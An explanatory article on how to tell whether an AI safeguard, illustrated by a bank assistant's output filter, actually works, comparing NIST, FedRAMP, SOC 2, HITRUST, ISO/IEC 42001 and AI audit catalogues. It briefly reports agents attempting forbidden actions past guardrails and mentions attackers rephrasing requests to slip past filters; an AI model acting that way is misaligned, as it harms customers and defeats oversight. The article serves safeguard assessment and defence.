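# When an AI risk safeguard counts as a verified control

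## What it means to say that a safeguard works

In AI risk management, a safeguard is any technical or human measure meant to lower a risk from an AI system. Common examples are content filters, access limits, human review and monitoring. Organisations that build or use AI keep a risk register, a running list of the risks they face, with a rating for each and a note of what they are doing about it. A safeguard becomes a control when staff enter it in the register as lowering a particular risk. They normally lower the risk's rating at the same time, which assumes that the control works. But people use "works" to mean several different things, some of which give no reason to lower the rating.

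Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in its app. The assistant can search the bank's records, so a reply to one customer might contain another customer's data. To prevent this, the bank has installed an output filter, which is software that scans each draft reply and blocks it if it finds such data. The bank's risk register lists "disclosure of other customers' data" as the risk, "output filter" as the control and "mitigated" as the status. The risk manager justifies that status by saying that the filter is on.

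That answer could stand for any of five claims:

1. Documented: a written description of the filter exists, including what it should block.
2. Configured: the bank has installed the filter and set it up as the description requires.
3. Operating: the filter runs on all of the assistant's replies.
4. Effective: the filter can recognise disclosures and stop them.
5. Sufficient: the filter stops enough disclosures for the bank to accept what still gets through.

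"The filter is on" supports the second claim and perhaps part of the third. "Mitigated" needs the fifth.

### How each claim can hold while the next fails

A policy document may say that a filter blocks replies when the engineers have misconfigured it by leaving it in log-only mode, a trial setting that records what the filter would have stopped but lets everything through. Or the engineers may have set it to block only in the app's text chat, so when the bank adds a voice channel six months later, replies there bypass the filter. A filter can also "fail open", which means that if it does not finish in time under heavy traffic, the system sends the reply unchecked. Inspecting only the filter's settings would not reveal either of the last two problems.

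It is harder to check that a safeguard is effective than that it is operating, because a filter that misses every leak and a filter with no leaks to catch produce the same log. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe tasks in professional settings, tested two safeguard models, which are small AI models trained to flag unsafe prompts and replies, on the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which the researchers gave a policy matching the benchmark's criteria, reached a detection accuracy of 50.5%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which works from a fixed policy, reached 10.9%. The general-purpose models behind the agents did much better when prompted to act as judges, so the task was feasible and these two safeguards were weak at it. These results don't measure the performance of the bank's filter, which looks for leaked data in replies, but they are a good reason not to assume that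 the filter stops leaks just because every reply passes through it.

A filter can also stop some disclosures and still fall well short. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, with guardrails meant to block forbidden actions. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. The guardrails therefore stopped half of the attempts, but no bank would accept a filter that let half of all attempted leaks through. Whether a catch rate is high enough also depends on how many leaks the assistant drafts. The same rate may be enough for an assistant that almost never drafts one and far too low for one that drafts hundreds a day.

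The two rates in that experiment also matter because a clean incident record can have several explanations. If the bank has recorded no leak for a month, the filter may have stopped them all, the assistant may have drafted none, or leaks may have gone out unnoticed. According to the paper, evaluators who count only the harm that occurred will underestimate the harm that could occur if the guardrail failed. A clean record is therefore fairly weak evidence for the fourth claim, and even weaker evidence for the fifth.

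The order of the five claims is a little loose at the start, since a filter can run without documentation. From the third claim on, the order is strict, because a filter that does not run cannot stop anything.

Recent US guidance makes a similar distinction between having a control and knowing that it works. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026 that puts "control" and "assurance" under separate headings. Controls may prevent unsafe actions by an AI system, and assurance supplies evidence that those controls continue to operate effectively. (The OCC writes "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for what they used to call artificial intelligence.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards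 institute and two security agencies. It lists ten practices, of which implementing technical controls is the first and validating the monitors is the fourth. An organisation could do the first and skip the fourth, which is presumably why the agencies list them separately.

### The vocabulary of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, gives the broadest definition of risk in common use: the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, gives one that is easier to apply, in which risk is a composite measure of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. For the bank, the event is a reply that gives one customer another's data, and the consequences range from embarrassment to fraud against the customer whose data is disclosed. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the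 controls have taken effect. NIST points out that it falls directly on end users and affected people, here the customers, who have no access to the register.

ISO 31000 defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", but a note under the definition adds that "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Calling a measure a control therefore states only what it is meant to do. The bank is right to list its filter as a control, but the listing is no evidence that the filter has the intended effect. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, notes that a control usually comes with a control objective, a statement of what it should achieve. The bank's entry has none, unless one infers it from the name of the risk.

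People who don't work on the filter also read the entry. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, advises organisations to feed their registers of technology risk into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can weigh those risks with all the others. This is sensible advice, but it also means that a risk wrongly marked "mitigated" is passed up to those leaders. The board sees only a green cell in a summary, and nobody there can tell whether the filter has been tested or only switched on.

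To define "enough", the bank needs an acceptance threshold, which is the test result a control must reach before the bank relies on it. The bank must set the threshold before testing, because people who have already seen a score tend to find reasons why it is good enough. The bank will have to choose the figure itself. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), another chapter of the framework, leaves precise threshold values to human judgment. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence by researchers from many countries, found few shared metrics for how well safeguards perform in real use over time, so the bank has little to borrow from others.

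A safety case meets the same need more fully. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the bank's filter, the objective would be to keep disclosures below a chosen level, and the scope would be text replies in the app from the current model with the current filter. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), evidence can include tests and red-teaming (attempts to make the system fail, as an adversary would), comparisons with a baseline, expert judgment, and explanations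 of how the model produces its behaviour.

The remaining part, the argument, is nearly always missing from a register entry. If the bank's testers used invented accounts and wrote the questions themselves, someone has to explain why their results should hold for real customers. There may be a good explanation, but an entry that says only "mitigated" doesn't include it. A bank need not write a full safety case for every filter, but it could still ask what the objective, scope, evidence and argument would be for each entry.

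### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Verification checks whether a thing meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose. NIST, borrowing from the quality standard ISO 9000, describes validation as confirming by objective evidence that a thing meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

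Suppose the bank's filter is specified to block any reply containing an account number that does not belong to the logged-in customer. Testers plant thousands of such numbers in draft replies, and the filter blocks every one, so it passes verification. But the filter's purpose is to stop the disclosure of other customers' data, and it lets through a reply such as "your neighbour Mr Hale was refused a mortgage last week" because the reply contains no account number. No amount of testing against the specification would reveal this fault, because the fault is in the specification.

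A defective safeguard can also pass validation. An installation error might leave out half the rules of a filter meant to keep customers from getting at each other's data. If staff pose as customers for a week and none of their questions depends on the missing rules, their attempts to get at each other's data will fail and the filter will seem to serve its purpose. When people call a control "verified" in the ordinary sense, they mean that somebody has checked it and found that it works. That requires checking both that it was installed correctly and that it serves its purpose.

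"Verified control" is not an official term in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which NIST is now revising. The framework groups test, evaluation, verification and validation under the name TEVV. NIST describes this work as continuing throughout the life of an AI system, and the framework does not define a status that a control earns by passing. This fits NIST's aim to be non-prescriptive. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that recommends actions, also warns readers against treating them as a checklist.

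"Verified control" therefore needs a definition, as do two weaker terms. A configured control is one that an organisation has installed and set as intended, but whose effect on the risk nobody has tested. The bank's filter is a configured control, because the evidence shows only that it is switched on. An evaluated control has been tested against the risk it addresses and the result recorded, even if it failed. A verified control is an evaluated control that met a threshold set before the test, in the version and settings now in use. This definition covers validation as well as verification, because the test must address the risk itself as well as the specification.

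### Why the gap is wider for AI

An ordinary software control is often effective once it is configured. For example, a database rule that bars a clerk from a salary table gives the same result for the same request every time unless someone edits the rule, and there are few possible requests. Inspecting the rule's settings therefore shows most of what a test would. Four properties of AI systems make it unreliable to infer from a safeguard's configuration that it works.

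Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the bank's assistant might give nine harmless replies to the same question and then one that leaks information. If the filter is itself a language model, its decisions may vary too. Passing a single test on a single question is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works.

Customers can also type anything, in any language, over any number of turns, so no list of test questions covers every input. The bank's testers will think of the questions that people like them would ask. NIST says AI differs from traditional software in several ways, including that failures of large models are harder to predict, testing standards are underdeveloped, and testers struggle even to determine what to test. NIST also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

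Adversaries adapt to safeguards. Someone who wants another customer's data and is blocked by the filter will try a different wording, such as asking for the balance spelled out in letters or for a poem about the account holder. A test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, so some testers use adaptive testing, changing their approach in response to the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that developers had made their safeguards more robust, but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate and progress on worst-case robustness had been slow.

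Finally, the model behind the safeguard changes. The bank probably buys its model from a supplier, and an update may alter how the assistant phrases things, including leaks, while the filter and its settings stay the same. The filter's last test result then applies to a combination of model and filter that is no longer in use. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that under the OCC framework banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to non-determinism (variation between runs) and to models that suppliers continuously update. The framework sets no enforceable requirements.

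All of this is a matter of degree. Spam filters have faced open-ended input and adaptive opponents for decades, and some safeguards on AI systems are ordinary software. If the bank restricted the assistant's database access to the logged-in customer's records, the restriction would hold regardless of how the question was worded or which model sent the query, and a tester could check it much as they would check the rule on the salary table. The restriction would not require recognising disclosures in free text, which is the difficult part of filtering, though it would not cover data that reached the assistant another way, such as through training.

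## How security and audit standards tell a control in place from a control that works

Computer security had the problem of the bank's filter long before AI did. US federal agencies protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which SP 800-37 describes in full, has agencies install the controls in an Implement step and then find out whether they work in a separate Assess step. (The RMF is older than the AI Risk Management Framework and separate from it.) In the Assess step, an assessor determines whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" for the system's security and privacy requirements.

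These three parts line up fairly well with the claims about the bank's filter. The filter is implemented correctly if it is configured, operates as intended if it runs on every reply, and produces the desired outcome if it stops disclosures. Whether it stops enough of them depends on the wording of the requirement. "Filter replies for other customers' data" includes no minimum catch rate, so a filter that catches half of the leaks could arguably meet it.

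### The assessment procedure in SP 800-53A

Assessors use the method in NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*. NIST (2022) released Revision 5 in January 2022 to match the current catalogue, and NIST (2025) updated it in August 2025.

The assessor first splits a control into determination statements, each a single claim to check. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies this method to organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. In its worked example, a rule about administrator accounts, the assessor checks whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether they use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. Where a requirement leaves a value for the organisation to set, the assessor starts by checking that the organisation has set it.

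The closest control to the bank's filter in the SP 800-53 catalogue is SI-15, on filtering information output. Under SI-15, an organisation names the programs whose output needs checking and makes sure that the output is consistent with the expected content. There is no catch rate in it, so the bank would have to write its own statements, for example:

1. The bank has defined the largest share of drafted disclosures that may get past the filter.
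2. The filter scans every reply in every channel, including voice.
3. If the filter does not finish in time, the system holds the reply back.
4. The filter lets through no more than the share in statement 1.

Statement 1 is an acceptance threshold in NIST's format. If the bank has not set that threshold, an assessor cannot reach a finding on statement 4, no matter how many leaks they send through the filter.

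The assessor then chooses among three methods: examining the control, interviewing staff, and testing. Examining includes both reading documents and looking at the software itself. Testing means running the control under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For statement 2, an assessor might examine a diagram of the bank's channels, ask the engineers whether any channel bypasses the filter, and then send a planted disclosure through each channel. Statement 3 needs a test under heavy traffic. Statement 4 needs a test with many planted disclosures, since no document records how many the filter would miss.

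NIST grades each method by depth, which is how rigorous the work is, and by coverage, which is how much of the system it takes in. Both have the same three levels. For the filter, the levels of depth would look roughly like this:

| Depth | Examining the filter | Testing the filter | What the level supports, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the description and look at the settings | Send in draft replies, knowing only what the filter should block (black-box testing) | The control is in place and has no obvious errors |
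| Focused | Also study the design and the procedures for running it | Also know in outline how the filter connects to the assistant (grey-box testing) | Greater confidence that the control is correctly implemented and operates as intended |
| Comprehensive | Also analyse the detailed design and implementation | Also have the detailed design and source code (white-box testing) | Greater confidence still, including that the control operates consistently over time |

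For coverage, a basic assessment uses a representative sample, a focused one adds the items that matter most to the objective, and a comprehensive one uses a "sufficiently large" sample, for which NIST gives no figure. For software, coverage includes the number of test cases, so the bank and its assessor would have to agree on how many planted disclosures to send. Ross and Pillitteri say there is no expected number of methods or objects for showing compliance.

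The bank's risk manager, who says that the filter is on, offers evidence at the bottom of this scale. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* introduces a set of worked procedures from earlier revisions that assessors may still use. It calls the basic level of examination "observe", which means looking directly at a mechanism to see whether it is configured as intended. The next level, "inspect", requires active investigation, and the top level, "analyze", also requires thorough and detailed analysis. An assessor who only hears from the risk manager that the filter is on has conducted a basic interview and has not observed the filter.

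However, a "test" in an assessor's report may not show that a control works. NIST's examples of testing include testing configuration settings, and in its automated assessments a tool may simply compare a system's actual state with the desired one. Running a program every night to check the filter's settings against a list would therefore count as a test. This would be useful, because it would catch a filter in log-only mode by the next morning. But the bank could truthfully write "tested" in its register without anyone having tried to get a leak past the filter.

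NIST's levels of depth also fit AI safeguards poorly. They rank tests by how much the tester knows about the control's internals, which makes sense for ordinary software, where the source code shows what the program will do. If the filter is itself a language model, a tester can learn little from its code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) about which leaks it will miss. A black-box test with five thousand varied disclosures would probably be more informative than a white-box test with fifty, even though NIST would rate its depth as only basic. Knowing the internals still helps a tester decide where to attack.

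NIST describes what each level supports in terms of implementation and operation, and even at the comprehensive level it mentions effectiveness only as something the organisation can continue to improve. An assessment covers the desired outcome only if the determination statements include it. If the bank had left out statements 1 and 4, an assessment of statements 2 and 3 could be comprehensive and still reveal nothing about how many leaks get through.

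NIST encourages organisations to consider penetration testing, in which assessors simulate an attacker, as a way to understand the system, find weaknesses and gauge how much effort an attacker would need. It views such testing "not as a means to verify" the security features, because the technology organisations now use is so complex. The line isn't sharp, since NIST also lists validating existing controls among the things an effective penetration test does. NIST adds that the results come from particular assessors at a particular time under agreed rules. Red-teaming the filter would have the same limits. If a team tries for a week to extract another customer's data and fails, the bank has learned that the filter is hard for that team to beat in a week.

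The assessor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" for each determination statement. Ross and Pillitteri explain that "other than satisfied" may also mean that the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so the burden of proof is on the organisation. The bank's untested filter would receive "other than satisfied" on statement 4, although the bank's own register lists it as "mitigated". The bank would then fix the problem or enter it in a plan of action and milestones, which lists known deficiencies with dates for dealing with them.

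A finding about one control does not by itself establish how well the risk is controlled. According to *800-53a*, a set of notes on Revision 5, the failure of a single control may not affect the organisation's overall protection, and assessors can look at groups of controls that serve one purpose. If the bank also restricted the assistant's database access to the logged-in customer's records, a mediocre filter would matter much less. But if the bank relied on the filter alone, its finding on statement 4 would largely determine the conclusion about the risk.

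### What "implemented" means in a federal security plan

Most people who deal with these standards see a security plan more often than an assessor's report. To sell to US agencies, cloud companies go through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, and write a system security plan with an entry for every control. The FedRAMP (2023) template has five status boxes (Implemented, Partially Implemented, Planned, Alternative Implementation and Not Applicable) but none for "tested" or "effective".

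The company ticks the boxes itself, before the assessment. According to FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, a guide for cloud service providers, the independent assessor will mark a control "other than satisfied" if any portion of it is only planned or partially implemented. A company that ticks "Implemented" is stating that the control is ready for the assessor, who may still find that it falls short. A single control can also have two statuses at once. The playbook's example is a notice about system use that must appear before log-in and stay on screen until the user acknowledges it. A company whose system displays the notice but doesn't yet keep it on screen ticks both "Implemented" and "Planned".

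The same separation exists in OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security documents that NIST helped develop. In an OSCAL security plan, "implemented" means the control is fully implemented. Findings of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" go in a separate document, the assessment results, so a bank that copied only the plan into its risk register would lose those findings.

In certain low-impact services, FedRAMP has allowed companies to attest that some controls exist, with no documentation or independent assessment. This is reasonable where little is at stake, but it means a federal record can list a control as "implemented" when no outsider has checked it. Under the current labels, an AI safeguard marked "implemented" is a configured control at best. The labels may change, since FedRAMP now files one of its main plan templates under "legacy".

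### Who does the assessing

SP 800-53 includes assessment as a control, CA-2. The organisation writes an assessment plan, applies the three-part test to its controls at a frequency it chooses, and produces a report. The plan has to describe the controls under assessment, the procedures, the environment and the team, according to the older wording reproduced by AzAdvertizer, an index of cloud policies. An enhancement to CA-2 (an addition that strengthens the basic control) requires the assessors to be independent. NIST's standard selections of controls include this enhancement for moderate- and high-impact systems, and FedRAMP's template also includes it for low-impact systems.

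Independent assessors can work for the organization whose systems they assess. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Framework for Independent Assessment of Security and Privacy Controls* lets the department's own staff assess a system if they have no direct responsibility for it or for its security. By that standard, the bank's internal auditors could assess the filter, but the engineers who tuned it could not.

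FedRAMP is stricter. The assessor is an outside firm, and a firm that has advised a company on a cloud service may not assess that service for two years. The company still reviews and approves both the assessment plan and the final report. This is reasonable because the company knows its own system and can correct mistakes, but it also gives the company some influence over what the assessor examines. A bank in that position could approve a plan that covered text chat but not the voice channel, and the report would then omit the voice channel even though all its findings were accurate.

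### SOC 2 reports and HITRUST scores

Private companies are more likely to meet the distinction in a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only the security criteria are compulsory (*Everything about SOC 2 Type I*, 2023).

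In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on operating effectiveness, which means whether the controls worked in practice over a period, commonly three months to a year. The Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results, including any exceptions.

Suppose such a report covered the bank's filter. For Type 1, the auditor would consider whether the filter, as the bank describes it, would meet the criteria if it worked. For Type 2, the auditor might check the logs for a sample of days to see that the filter ran, then check that someone had approved each of a sample of changes to its settings. These checks have a decent chance of uncovering a month in log-only mode, which a Type 1 report dated before or after that month would miss.

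When auditors assess "operating effectiveness", they judge a control against the company's own description of it. If the bank describes its control as "a filter scans every reply before the app sends it", a filter that scans every reply but misses most of the leaks has operated effectively in the auditor's sense. If the description is "each month, staff send 1,000 planted disclosures through the filter, and it blocks at least 990", the auditor has to look at the monthly results. Both descriptions could appear in a clean Type 2 report, but a customer could learn much about leaks only from the second. A reader should therefore check the description before relying on the auditor's opinion.

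HITRUST, a US organisation whose certificates are common in health care, reflects part of this difference in its scores. In its most demanding assessment, the r2, assessors score each requirement out of 100 on five maturity levels: policy (15 points), procedure (20), implemented (40), measured (10) and managed (15). "Measured" means the organisation checks whether the control is working, and "managed" means it acts on what it finds. A fully documented control that nobody has installed would therefore score 35. Installing it fully would raise the score to 75, even if nobody checked whether it worked.

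The scale is better than a single "implemented" box because a customer who sees the breakdown can tell whether anyone has been measuring the control. But an organisation can earn the certificate without points for the optional measured and managed levels, so the bank could have a HITRUST-certified filter and still not know its catch rate.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. An outside body audits the organisation's AI management system, which is the standard's term for the policies, roles, risk assessments and routines used to run its AI work. Certificates normally last three years, with annual surveillance audits in between.

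Three of the standard's requirements bear on whether safeguards work. The organisation must produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or excluded controls. It must evaluate performance, which includes deciding what to monitor and measure, how, and when. It must also run internal audits to check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own rules.

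The auditor certifies the management system as a whole, so a certificate does not prove that any one safeguard works. Listing the filter in the statement of applicability records a decision to use it. The standard requires the organisation to verify that its treatment of AI risks is effective, but the organisation chooses how, and the certification auditor looks at a sample of the resulting records. The bank could pass with a filter that had never been tested with a planted leak, if its process was defensible and the sample left out the filter's records. The certificate may also cover only a part of the bank that has nothing to do with the assistant.

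A certificate is still useful to a customer or regulator. If the bank holds one whose scope includes the assistant, somebody there should be responsible for the filter and should have decided how to measure its performance. The customer or regulator then has reason to expect that measurements exist, and can ask for them.

### Catalogues written for AI

General security standards barely cover attackers who rephrase a question until the filter lets the answer through. NIST is preparing overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a separate catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix, with instructions for auditors. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, covers audits of companies that develop, train and distribute models, such as the bank's supplier.

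The control closest to the bank's filter is AIS-10, output validation, under which a company validates, filters, modifies or blocks output that shows adversarial patterns, failure patterns or unwanted behaviour. The guidelines give the auditor seven steps. In the first three, the auditor establishes that the company has suitable processes, documentation and technical controls. The auditor then confirms that the company regularly red-teams its models' outputs and that the findings lead to better controls. Next, the auditor verifies that the monitoring and output controls are effective and that the company uses relevant metrics. Finally, the auditor confirms that the company regularly reassesses and updates the controls.

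An auditor who followed all seven steps carefully could not pass a filter merely because it was on. This makes the guidelines a much stronger test than SI-15, which does not consider an adversary. But much of the evidence would be second-hand, since the company does the red-teaming and the auditor reviews it. The guidelines also set no minimum catch rate or number of attacks, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter and both claim to have followed the guidelines.

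Another control, AIS-05, comes close to setting an acceptance threshold. It requires a testing strategy that includes criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and new versions. Its five audit steps cover the testing process, automated tests, a record of changes, adversarial testing and alignment with good practice, but none has the auditor check what the criteria were or whether the latest version met them. An auditor would have to add that check to decide whether a control should be called verified.

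The guidelines are firmer about what happens after something changes. The auditor confirms that the company revalidates its security controls after significant model updates and retests models after fixing a problem, under adversarial conditions where applicable. For independent assessment in general, the auditor collects any SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports and confirms that they cover the model's training environment, data pipelines and deployment. Using these reports saves work, but an AI audit that relies on them also has their limits. If the SOC 2 auditor checked only that a filter ran, the AI auditor has evidence only that it ran until someone tests whether it works.

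AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, relies more on direct tests. It includes a review of policies and technical controls, as well as adversarial testing that third parties repeat about every quarter. For a safeguard such as the bank's filter, the testing is more useful evidence, because an outsider would have tried to get something past it.

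### Whether audits reward paperwork

A common objection to all these schemes is that they reward organisations for writing well about their controls. NIST denies that this describes its own method. When it announced the Revision 5 draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that the purpose of assessing controls is not to complete checklists, issue pass or fail results or produce paperwork to satisfy an auditor.

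Some evidence from practice supports the objection. FedRAMP's playbook advises any company without a strong technical writer to hire one, and its criteria for accepting documents include correct grammar and sharp graphics. Graduate School USA's *NIST 800-53*, a course outline for practitioners, lists generic language and stale documentation among the common errors that cause assessments to fail. NIST's two possible findings are also fairly close to pass and fail.

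An audit can leave out effectiveness altogether. The Government of Canada's *Blended horizontal engagement information technology security part 2* examined the security self-assessments of small government departments. The auditors assessed documents from three departments, and the audit expressly excluded testing whether the security controls were effective. They also warned that their results could not be extrapolated to all 36 departments that had taken part. This was a legitimate audit of self-assessments, but someone who heard only that auditors had reviewed the departments' IT security might well assume that they had tested the controls.

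Still, some of the attention to documents is justified. An assessor cannot test the bank's filter without knowing what it should block and which channels it should cover, and an out-of-date description could easily lead everyone to overlook the voice channel. Besides documents, FedRAMP requires assessors to test the company's controls and deliver a plan for penetration testing.

The objection therefore applies to many audits, but it misdescribes what NIST's procedure allows. Under SP 800-53A, an assessor can examine, interview and test, and a lazy or underfunded assessor will rely mostly on the first two. The assessment plan records the methods, objects, depth and coverage that the assessor selected. If the bank's board sees "satisfied" beside the filter, it can check the plan to see whether the assessor read a policy, interviewed an engineer or sent five thousand planted leaks through the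 filter.

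## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out how an AI system will be used and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for reaching those outcomes.

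Unlike NIST's older Risk Management Framework for security, the AI RMF has no separate Implement and Assess steps. The two are easy to confuse, so a bank that says it "follows the NIST framework" might mean the older framework's procedure, which ends in a finding for each control, or the AI RMF's set of outcomes, which the bank interprets for itself.

### The bank's filter, subcategory by subcategory

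Nine subcategories matter most for whether a safeguard works. Suppose the bank applies all nine to its output filter. The filter is on, but nobody has tested it with a leak.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in short | Would the untested filter satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Map 4.2 | The organisation has identified and documented its internal risk controls | Yes |
| Measure 1.2 | It regularly assesses whether its controls are effective | No, but the assessment need not be a test |
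| Measure 1.3 | People who did not build the system take part in the assessments | Yes, if they assess other parts of the system |
| Measure 2.3 | It has shown how the system performs in conditions like those of real use | Yes, if the trial contained no leaks |
| Measure 2.6 | It has shown that the system is safe and the residual risk within tolerance | No, if the subcategory applies at all |
| Measure 2.7 | It has evaluated the system's security and resilience | Yes, if the evaluation left the filter out |
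| Measure 2.13 | It has evaluated its own tests and metrics | Yes, if it looked only at tests it had run |
| Manage 1.3 | It has planned and documented responses to its high-priority risks | Yes |
| Manage 1.4 | It has documented the residual risks to buyers and users | Yes, if it counts the risk as mitigated |

Map 4.2 only requires the bank to record its safeguards, so the register entry is enough, and would be enough even if the engineers had not installed the filter yet. The subcategory also covers third-party technology, so the bank should list any safeguards that its supplier built into the model.

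Measure 1.2 comes closest of the subcategories to separating a configured control from an evaluated one. It includes assessing the "effectiveness of existing controls", which a bank can hardly claim to do if it has never checked whether its filter stops leaks. But an assessment need not be a test. If staff met every quarter, found no leaks in the incident log and agreed that the filter was working, that would be an assessment of a sort, although a clean log is weak evidence. The bank would also satisfy Measure 1.2 if it tested the filter properly and the filter failed, because the outcome is only that somebody has assessed the control. Satisfying Measure 1.2 therefore shows at most that a control has been evaluated.

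Under Measure 1.3, the assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. An engineer from another team could count as involved by running the tests or just by reading the results afterwards.

Measure 2.3 calls for the organisation to demonstrate the AI system's performance in conditions similar to deployment, but this need not test a particular safeguard. The bank could try out the whole app, including the filter, on a thousand ordinary questions about opening hours and overdrafts. If the assistant drafted no leaks during the trial, the filter would have had nothing to stop, so even this realistic demonstration would not show whether the filter works. The measure also lets the bank measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively", so it need not produce a number.

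Measure 2.6 is the most demanding of the nine. In it, NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". To do that, the bank would have to estimate how many leaks reach customers, which requires knowing the filter's catch rate. It would also have to show that the system can fail safely, which would be hard if the filter lets replies through unchecked under heavy traffic.

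But Measure 2.6 may not apply to the filter. It covers safety risks, which NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, explains in terms of danger to "human life, health, property or the environment". A leak of customer data is more naturally a privacy risk, which falls under Measure 2.10, where the organisation only examines and documents the risk. The bank could do that in a page of text without testing the filter on a single leak. A leak that leads to fraud arguably endangers property, but the bank is not obliged to read it that way.

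The framework also allows the bank to choose its pass mark after seeing the test results. Another subcategory, Map 1.5, calls for an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances, but users may perform the framework's functions in any order once a governance structure is in place. The bank could therefore test the filter, see that it stops 80% of leaks and then decide that 80% is tolerable. Setting the acceptance threshold before the test would prevent this.

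A security evaluation under Measure 2.7 ought to include the filter, since extracting another customer's data is an attack. But the wording lets the bank choose the scope, so an evaluation of only log-ins and encryption would also fit. Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates whether its tests and metrics work, which is a good idea that few security standards spell out. If the bank tested the filter only with account numbers, a reviewer might notice that a leak can also be a sentence about another customer's mortgage. The measure helps less if the bank hasn't tested the filter, although a conscientious reviewer would point out the omission.

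To satisfy Manage 1.3, an organisation must have "developed, planned, and documented" its responses to high-priority risks. It doesn't have to carry them out, so the bank could satisfy Manage 1.3 with a plan to buy a filter next year.

### What the framework leaves out

The AI RMF's 72 subcategories contain no status for an individual control. By contrast, an assessor using SP 800-53A must reach a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and even a FedRAMP security plan has a box for "Implemented". Two organisations that both follow the AI RMF may therefore mean different things when they list a control, and a reader can't tell which of them has tested anything.

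The NIST AI Risk Management Framework sets no pass mark, which is understandable, but it also doesn't ask organisations to record the pass mark they chose beside the result they got. It doesn't require any particular test of a safeguard or a minimum amount of evidence, so an organisation could say it has assessed its controls after either an afternoon of trial questions or a six-month study.

The introduction to the Measure function does recommend testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation, and reporting how uncertain the measurements are. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, interprets Measure as a call for regular testing of validity, reliability, safety and security, among other things. This is a fair account of the function's aim. But the recommendation is to test the AI system, and a bank can test an assistant at length without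 testing the one safeguard that its register relies on.

The framework lets an organisation record an untested control honestly. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook suggests adding a justification. The bank could therefore write "filter installed, effectiveness not measured, test planned for March" and still follow the framework, which does not require it to write "mitigated".

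### When a risk counts as mitigated

That decision has the largest effect under Manage 1.4, where the organisation documents the residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers", the people and companies that obtain the system from it. NIST defines these risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which appears to count each risk either in full or not at all. In the ordinary sense of the term, nearly every risk leaves some residual risk, however good the controls.

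Suppose the assistant drafts 200 leaks a month and the filter stops 90% of them. In the ordinary sense, the residual risk is the remaining 20 leaks a month, weighted by how much harm each does. Under a literal reading of Manage 1.4, however, the residual risk excludes those 20 leaks if the bank classes the risk as mitigated. The same would be true if the filter stopped 10% of leaks, or none, because the definition does not require any particular result for a risk to count as mitigated.

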